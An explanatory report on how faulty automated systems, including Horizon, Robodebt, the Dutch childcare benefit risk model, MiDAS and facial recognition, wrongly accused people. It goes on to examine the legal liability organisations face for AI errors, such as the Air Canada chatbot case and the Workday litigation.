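Kroll and colleagues give an example from the software industry. Large online services employ site reliability engineers, who agree with managers in advance on how much failure is tolerable. If the target is 99.9% availability, a service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up this "error budget", the engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Managers can usually overrule them but have to account for it afterwards, so the burden of proof stays with the people who want to launch.

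The method works partly because an outage is obvious within minutes and costs the company money. A wrong benefit decision takes longer to notice, and most of the harm falls on the household. Kroll and colleagues argue that when safety conflicts with an organisation's interests, the commitment to safety has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

Barkett and colleagues propose tracking every revision of AI developers' published safety policies to find out, before a disaster happens, whether the developers are drifting. If the companies are learning, the revisions should follow new information about safety, whereas if they are drifting, the rules should loosen when a competitor releases something. Barkett and colleagues have not yet run this test.

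## What happened to people wrongly accused by automated systems?

When an organisation ignores warnings about a faulty system, it can keep using the system's output against people for years. This happened at the British Post Office, in the benefit systems of Australia and the Netherlands, and at Michigan's unemployment agency. Officials treated automated records as evidence of debt or dishonesty, and demanded money that many people did not owe.

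Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS were ordinary rule-based software. Only the Dutch authority used machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples.

### Horizon and the Post Office

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches under contract. They entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office called the difference a shortfall and usually expected the subpostmaster to pay it.

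Some of the shortfalls did not exist. In 2015, for example, a screen froze at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland while a subpostmaster was recording an £8,000 cash transfer. Each further press of the enter key recorded the transfer again, creating a false shortfall of £24,000.

The missing control was an independent check before the Post Office acted on a shortfall. The Post Office was the alleged victim and the investigator, and in England and Wales it was usually also the prosecutor. Subpostmasters could not look up the faults Fujitsu knew about or see whether its staff had changed their accounts remotely. The High Court later found that such changes were possible.

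The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before Horizon went live that it could show false losses and gains. Subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the system. In 2003 an expert appointed by both sides in a civil case reported that faults in Horizon could explain one branch's discrepancies. The Post Office settled that case but kept pursuing other subpostmasters.

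Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, Yorkshire, refused to pay a shortfall of £25,859 at his branch. He represented himself in court and asked for details of the 12,000 to 15,000 calls a month that other subpostmasters had made about technical problems, but the Post Office did not provide them. Castleton lost, faced £321,000 in legal costs and went bankrupt. The Post Office's solicitor told the inquiry in 2023 that the Post Office had known Castleton could not pay, but had wanted to show that it would defend Horizon, its accounting system.

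The Post Office stopped prosecuting people based on Horizon data in the autumn of 2013, while prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland continued for some years. In 2019, twenty years after the rollout began, the High Court accepted the main arguments of about 555 claimants. They settled for £58 million but had £12 million left after legal costs, or roughly £22,000 each. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

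A version of Horizon is still in use. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, began with the working assumption that it was much more robust than earlier versions. He now says newer evidence from Fujitsu and subpostmasters may not fully support this.

### The people Horizon harmed

The most common count of the wrongful convictions is more than 900, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of these cases. But Williams thinks courts across the United Kingdom probably convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 people, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted. Neighbours still shunned many of them, especially if their branch had closed, and an acquittal usually got far less publicity than a conviction.

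Innocent people often pleaded guilty. Many were charged with both theft and false accounting, and Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many of them to admit false accounting. Pleading guilty to it would probably lead to a suspended or community sentence, while a theft conviction would probably mean prison. Each plea would also have made Horizon look more reliable, since the accused had apparently confirmed its figures.

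Most of the victims never went to court. The Post Office suspended thousands of subpostmasters, ended many of their contracts and made them pay for losses that did not exist. A subpostmaster might pay repeatedly from savings and then resign because the business could no longer cover the payments. Courts could order those convicted to hand over large sums or spend longer in prison, and some people went bankrupt.

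In March 2025 the Post Office told the inquiry about 13 people who, according to their families, took their own lives because Horizon showed a false shortfall. Six of them were former subpostmasters. Williams wrote that he could not make a definitive finding that Horizon caused all 13 deaths, but that he did not rule it out as "a real possibility". He had no medical evidence, and the inquiry has no power to decide civil liability. At least 59 people also gave evidence that they had contemplated suicide because of Horizon or the Post Office, including ten who had attempted it.

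The Post Office did not cross-examine these witnesses, and Williams has made no findings of fact about their individual cases. Their accounts are strong evidence of how people experienced the accusations, but they can't show how often Horizon caused a particular illness or death.

By September 30, 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1,731 million in redress for the Post Office Horizon scandal, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That averages about £124,000 each. Most of the money has gone to people without convictions. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) puts payments at £1,026 million under the main shortfall scheme and £387 million under the two schemes that cover convictions. Legal fees for running the schemes had reached a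 further £126.1 million by the end of June, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). That figure excludes claimants' own legal fees.

The Post Office scandal has still not been fully put right. From November 2026, people who accepted a fixed offer of £75,000 will be able to argue that it was too low (Lloyd, *Post Office scandal*). The Department for Work and Pensions separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, and reviews of those cases have been delayed (Flinders, 2026, *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*). Police are focusing on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution, but they do not expect to have the files ready for charging decisions before late 2027 (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal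 probe*).

### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made the document inaccurate.

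Parliament repealed section 69 on the Law Commission's advice. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the accused need only show that the software may have malfunctioned, and the prosecution then has to prove that it worked.

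This standard was harder to meet than it sounds because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence needed to meet it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that subpostmasters were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find faults in Horizon. They could say that no cash had gone missing, but this did little to show their innocence because a guilty person would say the same.

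The presumption can mislead a court even when the software nearly always works. Nobody knows the real rates, but suppose that in a given year one branch in 1,000 has a thief and the software creates a false shortfall in one branch in 200. Across 11,000 branches, there would be 11 real thefts and about 55 false shortfalls. The software would be right about 99.5% of branches, yet five out of six people with a shortfall would be innocent. A court that asked only whether the software usually works would be wrong in most of these cases.

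There are practical reasons for a presumption. Computer evidence appears in a huge number of prosecutions, including high-volume driving offences, and the Ministry of Justice warns that section 69 would now cover even text messages. The Ministry suggests limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts and automated fraud findings. This would exclude records that a device merely captures, which it says include emails, photographs and breathalyser readouts. The boundary looks hard to draw, since a breathalyser also calculates its result.

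Reform has been slow. The Ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025, with a response promised "in due course". In February 2026, the law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would make computer evidence meet admissibility requirements (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). By the debate on March 10, the government seemed to prefer changing the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained that this would leave the presumption in place (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

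In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Lack of access is probably the more important problem. Under a rule like section 69, the Post Office might have called a witness to say that Horizon worked, as it had insisted for years. The subpostmasters also needed the error logs and the record of other people's complaints.

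The Post Office is also still defending convictions from before Horizon that involved Capture, an accounting program some branches used in the 1990s. Capture was not networked and ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

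### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with the annual income in their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. If the person did not supply payslips, the system divided that total evenly between the fortnights.

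Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. The system spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights of the year, at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If each dollar of income reduces the benefit by 50 cents, she gets a bill for A$6,500 that she does not owe.

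The method could produce false debts even when every calculation was correct. Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose income was steady, and many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady.

Before Robodebt, staff looked into discrepancies themselves and could phone employers for pay records. The new scheme removed that control and left claimants to find the evidence, and some had to find payslips from jobs they had left five years earlier. By late 2016, the automated process was sending about 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of cases the old process had handled in a year. The government could also add a 10% recovery fee to a debt and take money from tax refunds.

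Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not appear lawful. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. An appeal against his rulings would have brought the question before a higher body, but the government did not appeal, and it did not change the scheme. Decisions at that level were not published, so later claimants could not easily learn about them.

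The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the commission that their sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices, and both blamed the scheme.

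The 2015 budget had forecast savings of about A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the government refunded or cancelled the debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in a first class-action settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, because the commission had uncovered evidence that the claimants did not have when they first settled. The two settlements alone equal about a third of the forecast savings.

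### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to help decide which applications to check. The model, trained on earlier applications, gave each new one a score. Officials examined those with the highest scores, but the model gave them no information on why a score was high.

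One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Parents with a foreign background or a low income were more likely to be checked, so officials were also more likely to find mistakes in their paperwork. If these mistakes are fed back into a model as examples of risk, they can reinforce the bias.

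The greatest damage came from a recovery rule that officials and judges had read into the law, rather than from high scores, which did not themselves take anyone's money away. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. If a family received €10,000 and could not prove that it had paid the last €200 of its own share, the tax authority could demand the full €10,000 back. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of the normal repayment plans.

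In some of the scandal's investigations, officials suspected a whole childminding agency and stopped the benefits of every family that used it. These investigations began with human suspicion rather than a model's score. Nobody has shown how many victims came to officials' attention because of the model, so it would be wrong to attribute all the harm to machine learning.

Two controls were missing: a limit to keep penalties in proportion to mistakes, and a way for parents or officials to find out the reason for a score. In March 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority advised that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. That August, the National Ombudsman published a report criticizing the authority's treatment of the same parents.

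The all-or-nothing rule lasted until October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court changed its interpretation of the law. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

More than 40,000 parents have since been officially recognised as victims. Many lost their homes, jobs or marriages. Over 2,000 children from these families were placed in care, but the scandal's part in this is disputed. Statistics Netherlands compared the families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. The comparison measures an average effect, so it can't rule out that debt led to a placement in particular families.

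Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, so the minimum payments for 40,000 parents come to €1.2 billion. The government's estimated cost for the whole repair operation had passed €5 billion by 2022 and has risen since. The crackdown followed a 2013 scandal over benefit fraud by a Bulgarian gang, which cost the state about €4 million.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system compared what claimants reported with records from their employers. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and then decided whether they had committed fraud.

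Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. A claimant who did not reply within ten days could be found guilty of fraud by default. Some who replied picked an answer from a short list, and the system's rules treated that answer as an admission. In some cases MiDAS also created discrepancies itself by spreading wages evenly over a period, much as Robodebt did.

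Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records can't show. The missing control was a person to check whether the claimant had meant to deceive anyone. The agency had cut hundreds of jobs around the time it introduced the system. Michigan could charge a penalty of four times the disputed amount on top of repayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

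Claimants were filing individual appeals well before lawyers challenged MiDAS in federal court in April 2015. Later that year, the agency stopped using MiDAS alone to decide whether claimants had committed fraud.

In its first review of MiDAS, the agency reversed 20,965 of the 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement. This is the source of the best-known figure about MiDAS, its 93% error rate, which applies to those automated findings and not to all unemployment claims. A reversal meant only that there had been no fraud, so some of these claimants may still have received more than they were due.

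A larger review in 2017 found a lower error rate. Of 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, about 85% were wrong. The agency also reviewed 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff involvement seems to have reduced errors, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even so, a 44% error rate is too high for staff involvement to count as a working safeguard.

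Together, the two groups contained about 44,000 wrong findings. The state had refunded about $21 million by 2017 and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action. These sums are small compared with those in the other three cases. That may partly reflect how little of the harm Michigan has paid for, since the fund that received the agency's penalties and interest grew to about $155 million while MiDAS was in use.

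### What repair has cost

The table summarizes the four cases. The amounts are not directly comparable because some are payments, some are estimates and some include refunds of the victims' own money.

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Accounting software with fixed rules | Fixed rule (income averaging) | Learned risk score, plus a fixed recovery rule | Fixed rules |
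| Early warning | 1999, before rollout | Late 2014, before launch | March 2017 at the latest | April 2015 at the latest |
| End of the practice | 2013 for Post Office prosecutions | November 2019 | October 2019 | 2015 |
| People affected | About 1,000 convicted; over 14,000 compensated | About 433,000 | Over 40,000 parents | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings |
| Money at stake for the organisation | Shortfalls in branch accounts | A$1.7 billion in forecast savings | A fraud of about €4 million prompted the crackdown | Penalty fund of about $155 million by 2016 |
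| Cost of repair | £1,731 million by September 2026, plus legal costs | A$1.76 billion in debts refunded or cancelled; A$587 million in settlements | Over €5 billion (estimate) | About $21 million refunded; $20 million settlement |

The delay between warning and withdrawal ranged from months to 14 years. Robodebt and Horizon would have been cheapest to correct before they started, because someone involved already knew of the fault and no one had yet been asked to pay.

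### Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition matches

Police today use facial recognition software that has learned from large numbers of photographs to turn a face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. They submit an image, often from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces from a database such as driving-licence photos.

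A large database is likely to contain people who look like the suspect. If the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million, a search of ten million photos will produce about ten false matches. If the culprit's photo is not in the database, every match is false. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many programs it tested wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though the gap varied greatly between programs.

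In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had linked a poor-quality image of the thief to an old driving-licence photo of Williams. A detective then showed a line-up that included the photo to a security contractor, who had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

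The line-up depended on the software's match, although it looked like separate evidence. The software had searched for the face most like the one in the footage, so a witness who compared the line-up with the footage was likely to choose the same man, whether or not he was guilty. An alibi, phone records or a fingerprint would have been independent evidence, because they don't depend on what a person looks like.

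Five years later, police in New York arrested Trevis Williams (no relation to Robert) after a similar search and an identification by the victim. He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and his phone records showed he was miles away. He spent more than two days in jail.

By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that involved facial recognition. That is far fewer than the 44,000 wrong findings in Michigan, but it includes only cases that became public. Police often don't tell defendants that they used the technology, and nobody knows how many searches lead to an arrest, so it is impossible to calculate an error rate.

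Police departments commonly describe a facial recognition match as a lead that officers must confirm, but some officers have treated it as an identification. The missing control is a requirement for independent evidence before an arrest. Detroit police accepted this requirement in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, who received $300,000. They agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

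The English presumption that a computer was operating correctly is also of little use for facial recognition. When Horizon showed a false shortfall, the computer was malfunctioning, and an accused person could at least in theory have proved it. A face-matching program only estimates how similar two faces are, so it may return the wrong person while working as designed. Academics from Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry of Justice that they consider both section 69 and the presumption outdated for systems whose output is a probability, including biometric ones.

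### How an error became an accusation

In all five cases, the accused had to disprove a record that they could not inspect. The subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's error logs, the Dutch parents could not learn why the tax authority had chosen them, and Robert Williams could not question the software. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough to check by hand, but its letters did not make the averaging clear, and claimants needed old payslips to show that it was wrong. The people with the least money and time had to do an investigation that the organisation accusing them had decided was too expensive.

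The organisations also penalised people before checking whether the accusations were true, or without checking at all. The Post Office suspended subpostmasters over apparent shortfalls, the Dutch authority stopped benefits while it investigated, and Michigan seized tax refunds from people who did not know they had been accused. These penalties made the accusations harder to fight, because someone who has just lost their income can't easily pay for a lawyer or an accountant. Many people paid debts they did not believe they owed because they could not afford a dispute, and the organisations could then count those payments as successful recoveries.

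Finally, the organisations treated each complaint as an isolated case. One unexplained shortfall in Bridlington might well be a subpostmaster's mistake. Thousands of calls a month from across the country would be much harder to explain as mistakes, but Castleton could not get the details of those calls, and the judge decided his case without them. Carney's rulings on Robodebt each helped one claimant and left the method in place. An organisation that handles complaints this way can lose many appeals without having to examine whether the system is at fault.

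Like the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters, these cases are well known because they ended badly, so they can't show how often automated checks accuse innocent people. Some of the people these systems flagged had been overpaid, and a few had committed fraud. Investigators can also accuse people wrongly without a computer, as they did in the Dutch investigations of whole agencies. Automation mainly changed the scale. A caseworker with a mistaken belief about averaging might have raised a few hundred false debts in a career, whereas Robodebt could send 20,000 letters in a week.

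The benefits office with the doubled wages could easily repeat this pattern. A claimant who objected to her debt would have to explain a figure she couldn't see, and a caseworker would correct her record and close the complaint. The other 2,999 households would then each have to find the same duplicate payslip, unless someone at the office noticed that all the complaints involved the same payroll company.

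## Who is legally liable, and how does liability build up?

An organisation that relies on a faulty automated system may have to compensate the people it harms, and the first claim can be small. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 because its chatbot gave a customer the wrong advice.

### Air Canada's chatbot

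Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused.

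Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal summarized this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a claim that news reports often attribute to the airline itself. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

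Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, an old legal ground that requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. None of these elements depends on how a chatbot works, so the claim could succeed even though Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about its own.

The ruling carries little weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case from written submissions. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a legal mailing list, calls the ruling low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, gives it more credit, describing it as an incremental step beyond earlier law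 on pre-programmed tools. Dickinson Wright, a US law firm, writes in its article *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that American courts will probably reach the same result.

### One system, many claimants

Air Canada could easily afford C$812, but a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question. If 10,000 passengers each lost C$650 this way, their losses would total C$6.5 million. Few people would go to a tribunal over C$650, and if only one in 100 did, the airline would pay about C$65,000. How much the airline pays therefore depends heavily on whether the passengers can sue together.

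To sue as a class, people generally need a question that a court can answer for all of them at once. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women accused the retailer of discrimination in pay and promotion. The US Supreme Court refused to let them sue as a class, largely because individual managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. An organisation that replaces such managers with one AI system loses much of this defence.

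The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* could make a developer liable for decisions that its customers made with its product. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use it and got no offers. He argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, a federal court in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let him continue with a claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it to.

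In May 2025 the court conditionally allowed a nationwide collective action on age discrimination. Mobley had proposed that it cover everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and been denied a recommendation, according to the order reproduced in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) puts the likely size of the group in the millions. The court accepted that the recommendation system could count as a unified policy, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley only had to meet a low bar. The final number could be far smaller, because each person had to opt in by March 7, 2026.

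In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had taken that view. The judge refused to dismiss the claims, and in June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed In Lawsuit* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated against anyone.

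A proposed class action against the insurer UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long older patients will need care after they leave hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A company that promises human decisions can therefore expose itself to liability if its staff follow an algorithm's estimates by default.

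The complaint's best-known figure, a 90% error rate, is an allegation and probably misleading. It comes from the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of members appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 180 reversals are weak evidence of whether the other 99,800 denials were right or wrong.

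### After the first warning

A negligence claim depends partly on what an organisation knew or should have known, so the first complaint can change its legal position for every later decision. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted in an e-mail to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. If the chatbot had misled another passenger a month later, the e-mail would have been strong evidence that the airline already knew about the problem.

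Suppose a claimant at the benefits office sends in a payslip on March 3 that proves the system counted her wages twice. The office corrects only her record, and on April 1 it underpays the other 2,999 households again. For the March payments, the office could argue that nobody had expected the payroll company to send duplicate records, but it could hardly argue that for the April payments. Courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the organisation, so the office may not be able to defend itself by showing that the complaint never reached a manager.

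A defendant can also owe more if it knew about the risk. In many US states, juries can award punitive damages on top of compensation when a defendant consciously ignored a danger. In Australia, the Robodebt claimants won their second settlement after new evidence came out.

This could give organisations a reason not to look for errors. The words "should have known" reduce that incentive, because a court can hold an organisation responsible for a problem that ordinary monitoring would have revealed. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also protects organisations that fix problems, because a claimant can't use a later repair to prove negligence. The benefits office could correct all 3,000 records in March without the correction itself counting as proof of fault.

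Another organisation's AI failure can also serve as a warning. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The case became famous, and later judges imposed harsher penalties. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The same year, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers from citing fabricated cases. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case.

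The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had passed 1,000 cases by the spring of 2026. Many of these cases involve people who represented themselves rather than lawyers, and the total leaves out inventions that nobody noticed. A lawyer who files an invented citation now can't plausibly claim that the risk was unknown.

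### When the records are missing

Air Canada lost two of its arguments against Moffatt because it did not produce documents. It relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but did not supply the relevant part, so Rivers rejected that defence. It also disputed the amount without showing what a bereavement fare would have cost. Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed the airline had withheld the evidence because it would not have helped its case. He accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 for each flight before taxes and fees.

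The benefits office, which stored only its final figures, could lose in the same way even against a claimant it had paid correctly.

From December 2026, missing evidence can matter more in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. But once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Article 10 of the directive then lets the claimant rely on several presumptions:

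| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence when required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
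| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these. Even so, they would have helped somebody in the position of the Horizon subpostmasters.

The directive wouldn't have covered most of the subpostmasters' losses, though. It compensates for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of private data. Purely financial losses and discrimination don't count by themselves, so a patient injured by faulty radiotherapy software could rely on the directive, but an underpaid household or a rejected job applicant couldn't. The directive applies mainly to manufacturers and importers. It normally doesn't cover a deployer unless the deployer sells the product under its own name or modifies it substantially.

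Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts would instead apply the older national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible.

The outcome is less clear if the company never kept a log, because it then has nothing to disclose. The claimant might still succeed by showing that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely. The EU's AI Act will address the problem more directly by requiring companies to keep logs for "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that decide on benefits, screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or support police work.

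A high-risk system will have to record events automatically. Its developer must design it so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and must account for automation bias in the design. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the training, competence and authority to do it. Assigning it to a caseworker who has 43 seconds per file and no power to pause the system would be poor evidence of compliance.

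The AI Act requires developers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require something different. Errors can go unnoticed for much longer. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, up to a usual limit of ten years after the product went on the market. A company that deleted its logs after seven months could therefore have complied with the AI Act and still lack the records it needs to defend itself.

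These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The EU has since delayed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. European claimants will therefore have new rights to evidence for about a year before companies have to keep AI logs.

Breaches of the oversight and logging duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small companies, the maximum is whichever amount is lower. Banned uses of AI carry higher fines, up to €35 million or 7%. Each country decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined, so a government benefits office might face no fine. The fines don't go to victims, who would have to bring their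 own claims.

### Contracts that pass the loss to the deployer

An organisation that pays compensation for an AI system's error often cannot recover the money from the developer, because the contract prevents it. The *AI Credits Terms of Service* (2026) of Sanity, a software company, are a typical example. They make the customer solely responsible for checking the AI's output and for anything the customer does in reliance on it, and Sanity provides the AI "as is", without a warranty.

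Meta's proposed 2026 commercial terms would have gone further by making business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features and for the content these produced, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026) adds that this would have included changes made by features that Meta had switched on automatically. Meta paused the terms in early November because of concerns from publishers and others about its web crawlers, according to its *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026). The pause therefore doesn't show that Meta has dropped the liability clause, and the company expects further consultation in early 2027.

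Meta's business customers already bear much of the risk under its other terms. Advertisers who create ads with its AI tools are responsible for deciding whether the output is correct and fit to publish. The terms for its AI business agents, which can answer customers' questions on WhatsApp, contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. A shop whose agent misstated the refund policy might have to compensate its customers and pay Meta's legal fees. National Law Review cautions that whether an indemnity can be enforced depends on its wording, the claim and the applicable law.

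Some terms also restrict how a customer can pursue legal claims. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* describes terms that required arbitration and ruled out class actions unless a business opted out of arbitration within 30 days. Lawyers thought the terms might also release OpenAI from unrelated claims, such as copyright claims over a publisher's website. OpenAI said it had not intended this and revised the terms on November 18, 2026. The revised terms still release OpenAI from claims connected with a business's own AI agent.

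A liability cap would have a similar effect. Suppose the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, which are £120,000. If the benefits office pays £2 million to the households with doubled wages and then proves that a flaw in the developer's design was to blame, the office still bears £1,880,000, or 94% of the loss, even though it doesn't control the model's design or testing.

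A contract binds only the parties to it, so a household can still sue the developer if the law gives it a claim. The Product Liability Directive bars companies from contracting out of their liability to an injured person. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and requires many other exclusions in standard terms to be reasonable.

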